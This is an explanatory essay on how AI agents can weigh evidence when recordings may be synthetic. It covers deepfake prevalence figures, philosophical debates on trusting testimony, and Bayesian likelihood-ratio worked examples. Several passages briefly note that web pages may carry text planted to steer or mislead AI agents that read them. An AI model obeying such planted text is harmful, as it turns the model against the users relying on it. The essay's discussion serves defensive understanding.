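# How AI agents should weigh evidence when any recording might be synthetic

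## What an agent faces when recordings are cheap to fake

An AI agent is a software system that takes several steps by itself, such as searching the web, reading files and using tools, to answer a question or carry out a task. Much of that work relies on evidence from other sources, such as a news photograph, a scanned contract, a witness's statement or a clip posted an hour ago. For most of the twentieth century, a convincing film or sound recording took money and skill to forge, so a recording was usually decent evidence that something had happened. Generative models, which produce images, video, sound and text on request, have made forgery much cheaper and easier. A recording is *synthetic* if such a model made all or part of it, whether or not what it shows is true.

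Examining a recording more closely is a poor defence. In a March 2026 YouGov poll for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026), 3% of UK adults said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. The poll measured confidence, and some of the 3% are presumably wrong. AI systems are not a safe substitute either, as chatbots made 39 major errors in the first five months of a Full Fact trial.

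An agent has to estimate how probable a claim is from the files, web pages and messages it can reach, and sometimes act on that estimate. Other people control nearly all of that material, and some of them want the agent to get it wrong. A web page can contain text written to steer any AI system that reads it. The agent can fail by believing a fabrication or by rejecting genuine evidence because it might be fabricated, and these failures are equally serious. An agent that trusted nothing would avoid the first failure completely but would be useless.

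### How the job differs from a human checker's

A human fact-checker can phone a press office, ask the person who filmed a clip for the original file, or visit the street where it was filmed. An agent usually has only the file, and sometimes that isn't enough to tell whether it is authentic. In 2025, Full Fact dealt with a fabricated article that was laid out like a Guardian piece and published under the name of Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary. If the imitation is good, an agent can't tell from the article alone whether Cooper wrote it. The newspaper or Cooper's office would have to confirm that, and Full Fact notes that such confirmation is often slow to get.

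An agent's training also stops at a date. A model whose training data ends in 2025 has learned that Nicolás Maduro is the president of Venezuela. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured him. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article, *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, describes what then spread on social media. An agent working from memory alone would find the story very implausible and might well dismiss it as fake. The capture was real, although many of the pictures were not. When a report concerns events after training ended, a conflict with the model's memory is weak evidence of anything.

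An agent can run dozens of searches while a person reads one page, which makes it good at finding an older copy of a clip that shows the caption is false. But it can also quickly collect thirty pages that all repeat one post and count them as thirty independent sources. Asking another AI tool the same question twice is not a check either. Gulf Today reports that Full Fact found AI-written search summaries giving contradictory results for identical searches.

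An agent that falls for a fake video may send an email, make a payment or change a database because of it, where a person might do nothing. Three days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, according to Gulf Today, a deepfake (a synthetic imitation of a real person) contained the false claim that Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, had withdrawn. An agent maintaining a voters' guide could have removed her within minutes for every reader.

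### The ways an item can mislead

People worry most about content generated entirely by a model. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which gathers monthly figures from fact-checking organisations, describes a typical case in *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), in which fabricated content showed a large crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb airport when there was no such crowd.

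An edited item starts from a real recording. After Maduro's capture, a picture circulated that appeared to show the mausoleum of Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, in ruins from an American strike. It was a real photograph from 2013 to which someone had added the destruction with AI. Audio edits can be smaller. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) describes how people used AI to insert racist remarks into match commentary during the tournament. Almost everything in such an item can be authentic, including the match, the stadium and most of the commentary, so checking that the match took place doesn't help an agent detect the edit.

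A staged recording shows real people acting. If a landlord films a friend playing a delighted tenant, the file has no trace of AI or editing because neither was used. Accusations of staging need the same care as any other claim. EDMO also lists doctored "proof" that Ukraine had staged attacks.

A miscaptioned item is genuine but is presented with the wrong time, place or event. One video with more than a million views on X was captioned as showing huge crowds supporting Maduro in Caracas "today", 4 January 2026. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien identify it as a march from November 2025 in which Maduro took part. A detector, which is software that estimates from a file's content whether it is synthetic, should pass this video because the footage is genuine.

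Selective use is even harder to detect, because the item can be genuine and the caption accurate. Full Fact looked at English local election leaflets from the first two weeks of April 2026 and found a chart or graphic in more than 50. At least 14 of those lacked reliable evidence for a specific claim about how local people would vote, or misled in some other way. Two leaflets from the same ward cited the results of an older election and left out a more recent by-election. An agent could verify every number on such a leaflet and still be misled, so it also has to work out what relevant evidence is missing and look for it.

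These kinds overlap. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) concerns an AI-generated clip that had been circulating since 2025 and was shared again in October 2026 as supposed footage of Ukrainian military losses. An agent might establish that the explosion is synthetic. Or, if the caption claims a recent event, it might find a copy from the previous year, which would disprove the caption regardless of how the video was made. Several kinds can also appear around a single event. Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page lists AI-generated footage and an old video of Dubai airport, both shared as pictures of the recent attacks on Riyadh airport.

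### "Is it AI-made?" and "is the claim true?"

During the Maduro weekend, a widely shared picture showed Maduro coming off an aircraft under American guard. It was very likely AI-generated, and several online media outlets wrongly presented it as a real photograph. Yet the news that most people took from it, that US forces had captured Maduro, was correct. No simple rule handles this case well. The four items below, all from the coverage by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, cover every combination of real or fake item and true or false claim.

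| Item | Made or altered with AI? | Claim attached to it | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of Maduro leaving an aircraft under guard | Very likely | US forces have captured Maduro | Yes |
| Picture of the Chávez mausoleum in ruins | Yes | US forces struck the mausoleum | No |
| Video of a pro-Maduro march | No | The march took place on 4 January 2026 | No |
| Hugo Chávez Foundation's video of the mausoleum | No sign of it | The building is intact | Yes |

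Whether the aircraft picture is real and whether Maduro was captured are separate questions. An agent that finds the picture is synthetic can no longer use it as evidence, but the claim that he was captured had plenty of other support. Narrower claims that rest on the picture alone, such as what Maduro was wearing, lose their only support. An agent should therefore write down the exact claim before it examines anything.

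A fake can count against the claim it was made to support, depending on who made it and what else they could have offered. If a company produces a forged receipt when asked for proof of payment, the forgery is a good reason to doubt that it paid, because a company that had paid could probably have produced a real one. The information warfare analyst Tal Hagin told Euronews that people uploaded AI images of Maduro in custody because at first there were no real ones to share. Those people had no better access to the truth than anyone else, so their images are almost no evidence of whether he was in custody.

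Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, gives a rough idea of how often synthetic content isn't substantively false. The researchers assessed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in the UK saw between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 94 created a substantively false or misleading understanding and that the other 18, about 16%, were only narrowly inaccurate. Because the researchers set out to collect misinformation, their sample was unlikely to include harmless AI illustrations, so the share that isn't substantively misleading must be a good deal higher among all synthetic images.

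Mixing up the two questions also leads people to reject what is real. Hagin described people who see five versions of Maduro in custody, in different outfits, and conclude that it must all be fake. Hagin also described people who call real videos AI because they don't want them to be true. This second habit makes possible the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake.

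### Some vocabulary

A few terms from probability and from archive work make it possible to be exact about all this.

A *prior* is the probability an agent gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. Before looking outside, someone in Madrid who hears that it snowed overnight should find this easier to believe in January than in July.

A *base rate* is how common something is in the relevant group. If two in every hundred fire alarms in an office block come from a real fire, and the rest from drills and burnt toast, the base rate of fires among alarms is 2%. Base rates are often the best source for a prior, but deciding which group is relevant is hard.

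The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a street is wet on 90 of every 100 mornings after overnight rain, and on 10 of every 100 mornings after a dry night, because a cleaning lorry has been past. A wet street then has a likelihood ratio of nine as evidence of overnight rain. A grey sky, nearly as common after dry nights as after wet ones, would have a ratio close to one and should barely change anyone's belief that it rained. A short formula combines this ratio with a prior.

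*Provenance* is where an item came from and what happened to it on the way. A used car's service book records its owners and repairs, and a sensible buyer learns more from that history than from the paintwork.

Sources are *independent* if their errors do not share a cause. Two kitchen clocks that agree are more likely to be right, unless someone set both from the same slow wristwatch.

### How common the fakes are

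Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. By October 2026, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked. The rise from 2024 is steep, but these figures don't form a single trend. Full Fact published a little over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, around 63 a month, so 27 would be about four in ten in an average month, well above "nearly a quarter". Either "suspected AI involvement" is probably a wider category than "AI-generated false content", or October 2025 was probably an unusually busy month.

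The European series is steadier. In October 2025, 210 of 1,722 fact checks (12%) concerned AI-made disinformation, according to EDMO figures reported in NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025). December 2025 set a record of 252 out of 1,605, or about 16%, according to EDMO (2026). EDMO counted 210 of 1,361 in June 2026 and 235 of 1,525 in September, both 15%. The number of AI cases was the same in October 2025 and June 2026, but the share was higher in June because fact-checkers published fewer articles about everything else. Since December, the series has fluctuated without a new sustained rise.

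About 85% of the September fact checks had nothing to do with AI, so an agent that only ran a perfect AI detector over every item would have missed most of what European fact-checkers corrected that month. Full Fact's June 2026 report likewise found that misleading use of genuine information was more common than outright fabrication, with statistics cited without a baseline and partial figures treated as final.

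These percentages don't give the chance that a random clip is fake, because fact-checkers choose to check things that look wrong, spread widely or could hurt somebody. Full Fact says the same about its own counts. In a hypothetical feed of 10,000 posts, 200 are AI fakes, a base rate of 2%. If fact-checkers pick up 20 of those fakes and 60 of the other 9,800 posts, AI fakes make up 25% of what they check, compared with 2% of the feed.

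Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) comes much closer to measuring the feed itself. The researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They gave professional fact-checkers a random sample of 500 posts per platform and country, weighted toward widely viewed posts. On TikTok, about 25% of the posts were false or misleading, and 24% of those contained AI-generated images or video, so about 6% of posts were both. The same calculation gives roughly 2% for YouTube, 1% for Facebook and 0.5% for X.

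Even these figures are not base rates for everything online. The posts covered subjects prone to falsehood, such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, and half the search terms were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, which raises the numbers. But the numbers also leave out AI content the fact-checkers didn't recognise, AI-written text, and AI-made posts whose message was true. The data are also a year old.

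An agent therefore has to consider where its item came from. A user who pastes in a clip and asks whether it is real usually doubts it already. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* notes how common it has become on X to reply to a questionable post with "@grok is this true?", addressed to the platform's chatbot. Clips that arrive this way are probably more like the ones fact-checkers review than the ones in an average feed. A news agency's archive contains far fewer fakes than either. An agent choosing photographs of bridges from that archive would reject many genuine ones if it used "nearly a quarter" as its starting estimate.

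## How much to trust a source before checking it

Testimony is a statement by a person or organisation that something is true, offered as a reason to believe it. Agents constantly encounter it in forms such as a user's account of what went wrong with an order, the caption under a photograph or a ministry's press release. An agent can check only a few of these statements, so it needs to decide how much to trust the rest before it starts checking.

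Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether to trust a speaker before checking. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, illustrates the dispute with a stranger who says she grew up in Spokane. The listener has no evidence either way about her honesty. Thomas Reid's view allows the listener to believe her, because people can take statements at face value unless they have a reason not to. David Hume's view requires the listener to first have some evidence that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about. Philosophers call Hume's position reductionism, because it reduces the right to believe testimony to ordinary evidence from observation and inference, and they call Reid's anti-reductionism.

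### Making speakers earn trust

The simplest reductionist argument is that witnesses across the whole human race have mostly turned out to be right, so people may believe the next one. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book *Testimony* did much to revive Reid's side, objected that nobody has made the observations this argument needs. Each person has checked only a tiny share of what others have told them, and most of what they would cite as confirmation came from other witnesses.

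Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, accepts that we can't justify our trust in testimony as a whole without relying on testimony, since every child acquires a language and a picture of the world by simply trusting adults. But she argues that a listener needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion, and that such grounds are often available. For example, someone who is notoriously wrong about many things is probably right about what they had for breakfast, while a normally careful person may be unreliable about a quarrel they are emotionally involved in.

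Fricker demands such grounds because anyone who understands what an assertion is already knows that speakers lie and make mistakes. A listener who believes an arbitrary speaker without any assessment ignores that knowledge. Fricker calls the opposing thesis "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

Fricker's account of trustworthiness is useful to agent designers. Roughly, a speaker is trustworthy about a claim on some occasion if the claim would be true if she asserted it then. This describes the speaker and her circumstances, so a listener can estimate it before considering how likely the claim is. Fricker keeps the two estimates separate so that any conflict between them is visible. Suppose an agent that remembers Maduro as president reads on a reputable news agency's site that US forces have captured him. The agent can count the conflict with its memory a little against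 the report, but if it also lowers its trust in the agency for publishing something so unlikely, it counts the same conflict twice.

The main reply to Fricker is that assessing speakers, as she requires, may take a lot of effort without helping. Research on lie detection suggests that people who monitor a speaker for signs of dishonesty (part of what psychologists call epistemic vigilance) do about as well as people who trust blindly. But an agent reading a web page has no face or voice to monitor. Looking up whether a source has been right before is a different task, and poor results at spotting liars are not much evidence against it.

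### Believing strangers by default

Tyler Burge defends Reid's position without relying on anyone's experience of witnesses. As Graham reconstructs the argument, a statement that a listener can understand is a sign of a rational source, because producing meaningful sentences takes a mind that works with reasons. A rational source is in turn a sign of truth, because such a mind forms mostly true beliefs and corrects its errors. So an intelligible statement is some sign of truth, and a listener may accept it unless there is a stronger reason not to.

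Burge argues that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. Rational people do lie when it suits them, but lying works against that function. A listener with no special reason to suspect a lie may presume that the speaker isn't lying.

Graham makes a good objection, which is that a thing can have a function it usually fails to perform. A rabbit's alarm system may go off more often when there is no danger than when there is, but its function is still to detect danger. So even if reason has the function of presenting the truth, we can't infer how often speakers present it. Graham grants that default acceptance is reasonable and rejects only this argument for it. Without the argument, the default has to rest on how people actually behave, which can differ a good deal between a village shop and an anonymous message board.

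Burge also requires accepting statements to be reliable only in normal conditions, roughly those in which people developed the ability to understand language. If conditions stop being normal and the listener has no reason to think so, the listener is still entitled to believe what they hear. Even a brain in a vat that hears only invented conversations could be entitled to believe them. This may be the right way to judge whether a listener is reasonable, but an agent that meets this standard can still lose its user's money by paying a forged invoice.

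### Recordings as a backstop

In the twentieth century, a recording could sometimes settle a disagreement between witnesses to a public event. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) argues that recordings supported testimony in two ways.

The first is acute correction, in which a recording exposes a false statement after the fact. Richard Nixon denied for months knowing about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official at Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, and she released an audio recording. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body, but he still lost his job.

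The second is passive regulation, in which people speak more carefully because a recording might turn up later, whether or not one exists. After firing FBI director James Comey in 2017, Donald Trump hinted that there might be tapes of their conversations. None emerged, and many observers took this as support for Comey, who knew about Nixon's tapes and had good reason to expect that his account might be checked against a recording. Rini considers this deterrent effect the more important of the two.

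She argues that recordings could settle disputes between witnesses because they gave viewers something close to perception. She describes looking at an 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento, which she had visited, and feeling that something was wrong with it. She later learned from a photograph that the painter had chosen a viewpoint that doesn't exist. She believed the photograph over the painting because the painter's taste had shaped the painting. If viewers have to rely on the maker of a video as they rely on a painter, the video becomes one more piece of testimony and can no longer settle those disputes.

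Rini worries more that people will stop believing anything than that they will believe fakes. After a few public disputes over whether a recording is genuine, which she calls backstop crises, a politician can dismiss any recording as a deepfake. People then also have less reason to be careful about what they might be recorded saying or doing.

People have long known that photographs can be faked, yet they kept relying on testimony. Rini gives four reasons why faked video may be different. Video grips viewers more than still photographs do, and machine learning lets people flood a dispute with conflicting fakes. Her other two reasons are stronger. One concerns how quickly a fake can be made. In 2016 Trump's campaign said that none of the more than 100 reporters and cameras present had captured an alleged assault by its manager, Corey Lewandowski. Reporters then found two videos from different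 angles, which were convincing partly because nobody could have faked them to order overnight. The other is that video has no similar backup to the one photographs had. She suggests that people kept trusting photographs after Photoshop because they could check them against video. When a 2019 picture seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger on stage, for example, a journalist went looking for the video.

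The Lewandowski argument has become stronger since 2020, now that people can make convincing clips in minutes. The claim about deterrence is harder to assess. Rini suspects that people have lied less since recording became widespread, but she offers cases rather than measurements, and she describes her predictions as speculative. Her examples also show that people can conclude too much from a genuine recording. According to one theory of the Kennedy assassination, investigators went wrong by assuming that Abraham Zapruder's film covered all three shots, when the first came before he started filming.

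Passive regulation gives an agent a reason to trust some statements more than others. A minister describing what she said in a televised debate knows that thousands of people can check her account. If she describes a private phone call, she has much less reason to fear being caught in a lie, so the agent should trust that account less, other things being equal.

### Losing the right to believe a recording by default

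Cavedon-Taylor writes in *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, that people ordinarily believe what they see in photographs and video unless they have a reason not to. The philosopher Oliver Laas argued in the journal *Synthese* in 2023 that this is a form of trust in the technology, like the trust of someone who presses a switch without thinking about the engineer. As Cavedon-Taylor describes the argument, deepfakes destroy that trust, and with it the entitlement to believe recordings by default. Recordings then become like handmade pictures, whose credibility depends partly on who made them. Laas thinks a reliable way of authenticating sources could restore the trust.

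In an example Cavedon-Taylor takes from the philosopher Richard Moran, a photographer says that she never meant her picture as a true record of what happened in the park. The picture is still as good a record as before, because the camera did the recording. If a witness takes back her statement in the same way, it is no longer evidence of what happened. A synthetic picture of the park is like the witness's statement, because no camera recorded the scene.

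But Laas's argument has a gap. Even if recordings now have no more authority than testimony, viewers should withhold belief by default only if Fricker is right in the older dispute about whether to trust what strangers say, which the dispute about deepfakes partly repeats. If Reid is right, people may believe testimony by default even though some people lie, and they could treat recordings the same way. Recordings would lose their authority to overrule witnesses, but viewers could still presume them accurate.

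Fakes could remove the presumption if they became common enough where the viewer is looking, but their mere existence can't, just as the existence of liars doesn't. Don Fallis's rival account holds that fakes reduce the amount of information a video carries, which makes the loss a matter of degree. Misleading AI posts were far more common on TikTok than on X in Science Feedback's sample, so applying the same default level of trust to all recordings would be badly wrong on at least one platform.

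### Were recordings ever special?

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, denies that recordings ever had the independence that Rini attributes to them. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even though no single person vouches for the reading. Similarly, someone who believes a news photograph relies on a whole practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who points out that digital photographs are easy to alter, but that people still trust those in newspapers because the profession punishes alteration. On this view, a deceptive deepfake breaks rules that people were already breaking. It makes recordings less reliable but doesn't turn them into a different kind of evidence.

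The history is his best material. In the 1860s William Mumler sold "spirit photographs", using double exposure to make ghosts appear beside living people. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert made pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune. He photographed the streets, posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of real communards and labelled the results with dates and names. As late as the 1930s, a historian thought they were real photographs of staged events. Some footage presented as naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898 showed toy boats. That same year, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". The *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing composite scenes in the 1920s.

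Press photography became trustworthy after that, with little help from detection technology. Reporters had already turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult while presenting themselves as a profession committed to facts. News photographers did the same, and treated colleagues who altered pictures as cheats.

Writing in 2022 and early 2023, Habgood-Coote argued that deepfakes were mostly crude and hard to make, citing a video of Volodymyr Zelensky in which his head sat off-centre on his neck. That no longer describes what people can make. His historical evidence still holds, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "people coped before", because the change in press photography took decades and worked on people who had names, employers and reputations to lose. Someone who posts a clip from a two-day-old account has none of these, so if trust in recordings rests on enforced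 norms, there is very little reason to trust that clip.

A similar problem affects a more optimistic argument by Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga, which Cavedon-Taylor summarises. They compare deepfakes to harmless snakes that copy the colours of venomous ones. The trick works only while the copies are fairly rare, because predators would otherwise learn to ignore the colours. They argue that photographs stay reliable partly because fakes are expensive to make and some kinds bring punishment. Fakes have since become much cheaper to make. Cavedon-Taylor adds that internet trolling also once looked self-defeating, but it became more sophisticated as it became normal.

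Keith Raymond Harris, also covered in Cavedon-Taylor's survey, offers a compromise. Deepfakes may threaten the value of bare footage, but they do much less damage to footage that a reputable outlet presents. Habgood-Coote notes that Rini would see this as conceding her point, since the viewer is now relying on the outlet. The disagreement hardly matters to an agent deciding what to do with a clip, because Rini, Laas, Harris and Habgood-Coote all give it a reason to ask who made the clip and who passed it on.

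### What carries over to an agent

An agent can apply Fricker's approach even though it has never met the people whose statements it reads, because personal acquaintance is only one source of evidence about a speaker. It can look up ten years of a newspaper's corrections in less time than a person takes to find one. Fricker requires that the evidence about a speaker not rest on that speaker's own word. This rules out the "About us" page, testimonials on a seller's own site and a certificate that the sender attached to the email, since a forger would supply these along with the claim.

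Burge's argument transfers badly to AI agents. Its first step is to infer a rational source from intelligible sentences, and language models now produce intelligible sentences by the million. *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (Burge 1997) ties the entitlement to a relation between assertions, reason and truth, so it doesn't cover output that a listener has no right to understand as assertion. If a spammer generates 500 product reviews and reads none of them, it is doubtful that anybody has asserted their contents. The presumption of normal conditions is also harder to justify. A person chatting to a stranger about Spokane has no reason to suspect a trap, but an agent on the open web knows in advance that some pages exist to mislead agents.

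The problem gets worse as an agent reads more pages. Suppose 1% of the pages it reads are plants, and its list of reasons for doubt catches 90% of them. Then one in every thousand pages it reads is an undetected plant. A person who reads five pages for a task would meet one about 0.5% of the time. An agent that reads 200 would meet at least one in about 18% of its tasks, if the plants are scattered at random. Deliberate attackers would instead find out which signs make the agent suspicious and remove them. Faking a positive ground for trust, such as a long public record of accuracy, is usually much harder than avoiding a known warning sign.

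The argument for default acceptance that holds up best is practical. As Rini says, anyone with limited time would know very little without relying on testimony. An agent depends on testimony even more, because nearly all its background knowledge came from text it took in during training without checking, much as Fricker's child takes in what adults say. If it suspended belief in all testimony, it would have nothing left to check a claim against.

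### The two rules

An agent built on Reid's view would accept what a source says or shows unless it knew of a reason for doubt, such as:

- strong evidence that the claim is false
- earlier errors or deceit by the source on this kind of subject
- a motive to mislead, or an emotional stake in the matter
- a subject that is hard to get right, or a source in a poor position to observe it
- a channel where fabrications are common.

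Fricker identifies two details that determine how demanding this rule is. The first is whether a reason for doubt must show that the speaker is untrustworthy or only raise the question. The second is whether the listener must look for such reasons or can wait until one turns up. An agent that waits will seldom notice anything wrong with a competent forgery, so a usable version of the rule must require agents to look.

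An agent built on Hume's and Fricker's view would leave a claim open until it had a reason to trust the source. One reason might be that the source has been accurate on similar subjects, provided the agent could establish this without relying on the source's own word. Another might be that the matter is so simple that the source could hardly get it wrong, and the source has no reason to lie. The source might also have known that a falsehood would quickly be discovered. For a recording, the reason might be that the people who passed it on would risk their jobs or reputations if it were fake.

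The two rules give the same answer in most cases where the agent knows something about the source, but they differ when it knows nothing. If a new account posts an unsigned video, an agent following the first rule believes it as long as a quick look turns up nothing wrong and fakes are rare in that channel, while an agent following the second waits before believing it. The second rule is better for recordings from unknown accounts, because the difficulty of faking and the penalties for it used to justify the presumption, and both are now mostly missing. Either rule works for a shop's opening hours on its own website, since the shop knows its hours and gains nothing by lying about them.

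The second rule disadvantages people such as a bystander who films a police beating but has no followers, employer or earlier record. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people in the US gave the victims a way to confront a public that had disbelieved them. If an agent labels such a video "unverified" and does nothing more, it has rejected genuine evidence, just as if it had called the video a fake. An agent that leaves the claim open must also look for grounds to judge it, starting with where the video came from.

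## Working out how much a recording should change a belief

An agent that leaves a claim open still considers it more or less likely, and each recording it receives should change that estimate by a definite amount. The rule for this is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The theorem then takes one line:

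odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it rained overnight. Seeing the wet street, with its likelihood ratio of nine, should move them to odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

For a recording, the ratio depends on three probabilities: *g*, the chance that a genuine recording reaches the agent if the claim is true; *f*₁, the chance that a fake reaches the agent if the claim is true; and *f*₀, the chance that a fake reaches the agent if the claim is false. A fake is anything the agent would mistake for a recording of the claimed event, including staged, edited and miscaptioned items as well as synthetic ones.

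If the claim is true, the agent might receive a genuine recording or a fake, and the chance of one or the other is *g* + *f*₁ (ignoring the very small chance that both arrive). If the claim is false, there is no genuine recording to receive, so the chance is just *f*₀. Dividing the first by the second gives:

likelihood ratio = (*g* + *f*₁) / *f*₀

Many forgers neither know nor care whether the claim is true. Fakes are then equally likely either way, both fake rates equal a single number *f*, and the formula becomes:

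likelihood ratio = 1 + *g* / *f*

Only the ratio between *g* and *f* matters. An agent with a public email address may receive ten times as many leaks and ten times as many hoaxes as one with a private address, but the ratio is the same for both.

### An anonymous clip of a finance chief

In a hypothetical case, an agent is doing due diligence for a company that wants to buy another, checking the seller's accounts, contracts and legal position. Someone anonymously sends the agent an audio clip in which a voice like that of the seller's finance chief admits that the company booked revenue before earning it. The claim to assess is that the chief said this, which is separate from whether the company did it.

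Before hearing the clip, the agent gives the claim a probability of 2%. It sets *g* at 0.02, which would be right if, for example, somebody recorded one in five such conversations and one in ten of those recordings reached the buyer. The table shows the results for three values of *f*, using 10,000 imaginary companies like this one. The chief made the admission at 200 of them and didn't at the other 9,800.

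| *f* | Genuine clips | Fakes where the chief said it | Fakes where the chief didn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the chief said it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 201 | 80% |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 21 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 2 | 98 | 3 | 5.8% |

The same clip can therefore be close to proof or barely worth mentioning, depending on a number that nobody can learn by listening to it. In the middle row, the evidence is strong but the claim is still probably false, because its probability before the recording was only 2%. Low starting rates also make a detector's flags less reliable. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives an example in which a detector catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, yet only about 48% of its flags are correct when 1% of all items are synthetic.

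From here on, *f* is 0.01, which is cautious but not absurd. Recorded calls with investors would give a forger plenty of the chief's voice to copy, and a rival bidder might gain if the deal collapsed. Across the 10,000 companies, the agent would receive 104 clips. Six of them concern companies where the chief made the admission, so the probability that the chief made it is 5.8%. The probability that the clip is genuine is lower, at 3.8%, because only four of those six are genuine and the other two are fakes that happen to depict something true.

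At 5.8%, the claim is nearly three times as likely as before, but still very unlikely. The agent would be wrong to report that the chief had confessed, or to delete the clip and report that it had found nothing.

### What convincing detail is worth

Suppose the chief sighs in the clip, a door closes and a phone buzzes on the table. To work out what such details add, let *a* be the share of genuine clips that would contain them and *b* the share of fakes that would. If fakes contain them equally often whether or not the claim is true, the ratio becomes:

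likelihood ratio = 1 + (*g* / *f*) × (*a* / *b*)

A forger can easily add a sigh and the sound of a closing door. If these sounds are as common in fakes as in genuine clips, *a*/*b* is 1 and the ratio stays at 3, no matter how lifelike they make the recording.

Suppose instead that the chief mentions the number of an unpublished contract, and the agent finds that number in the seller's confidential files. Perhaps one genuine clip in ten would include such a detail, but only one fake in a thousand would, because few forgers could know it. Then *a*/*b* is 100, the ratio rises to 201 and the probability rises to 80%. These figures depend on who the likely forger is. A disgruntled accountant with access to the files could add the contract number as easily as the sigh, so if most potential forgers were insiders, the number would be very weak evidence.

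Polish can even be evidence that a clip is fake, because secret recordings tend to be muffled and rambling, while a forger has good reason to produce a clear confession in two sentences. If half of fakes but only a tenth of genuine clips were that polished, *a*/*b* would be 0.2, and the probability would be 2.8%.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) argues that because a genuine scientific result nearly always looks convincing, how much its appearance proves depends almost entirely on how often a spurious result looks convincing too. Its example is software that uses brain activity to reconstruct what a person saw. With illustrative figures, a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90%, because an image generator fills in the details either way. Realism then has a ratio of about 1.06. A harder test is whether the reconstruction is good enough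 to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, passing has a ratio of 90.

Kamitani and Shirakawa also point out that processing a record after it was made can't add information about the event. Noise removal might help an agent hear words that are already in the clip. But if a tool sharpens a blurred face by generating plausible features, those features come from the tool, and the agent should give them no weight as evidence of who was there.

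### Exposed fakes and missing recordings

If the agent establishes that the clip is fake, genuine recordings drop out of the calculation and the ratio is *f*₁/*f*₀. In the finance-chief case this is 1, so the probability goes back to 2%. It doesn't fall to zero, because the chief may have made the admission even though this recording of it is fake.

When fakes tend to follow real events, *f*₁ is larger than *f*₀ and an exposed fake is weak evidence for the claim. If a real admission started office rumours that gave somebody the idea for a forgery, *f*₁ might be 0.015 while *f*₀ stayed at 0.01. The exposed fake would then have a ratio of 1.5 and raise the probability to about 3%. Similarly, an agent that had heard no news from Venezuela could have taken a sudden burst of AI images of Maduro in custody as a hint that something had happened, but one that had already read the news reports would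 have learned nothing more from the images, because the reports explained why people were making them. The ratio can also fall below 1, as with the company that forges a receipt because it has no real one.

The absence of a recording is evidence too, though usually very weak evidence. With *f* equal in both cases, its ratio is:

(1 − *g* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If no clip of the finance chief had arrived, the ratio would be 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, and the probability would have gone from 2% to 1.96%. Most private conversations leave no recording, so the lack of one is very weak evidence against the claim. It would be much stronger evidence if the chief had supposedly made the admission on a public call with hundreds of investors. The chance of finding a genuine recording if the claim were true might then be 0.95, and the ratio for finding none would be about 0.04, which would lower the probability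 from 2% to less than 0.1%.

*g* has to include the chance that the agent's search would turn up a recording that exists. In 2016, Trump's campaign argued that no camera had captured the alleged assault by Corey Lewandowski. That was reasonable for a room full of cameras, but nobody had yet gone through all the footage.

A missing digital signature works in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a setting in which 30% of recordings are fake and signing has reached 90% coverage. An unsigned recording that has passed a strong detector has only a 69% chance of being genuine, because most genuine recordings would have had a signature. Very few secretly made phone recordings are signed, so the lack of a signature on the finance-chief clip is little evidence that it is fake.

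### Why fakes weaken genuine videos

The table also illustrates Don Fallis's view that fakes reduce the information a video carries. Skyrms's *Signals* (2008) defines the information in a signal as the extent to which it changes probabilities, and Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) applies this idea to video. A video carries the information that something happened if people are more likely to encounter that video when the thing happened than when it didn't. The higher the ratio of the first probability to the second, which is the likelihood ratio, the more information the video carries.

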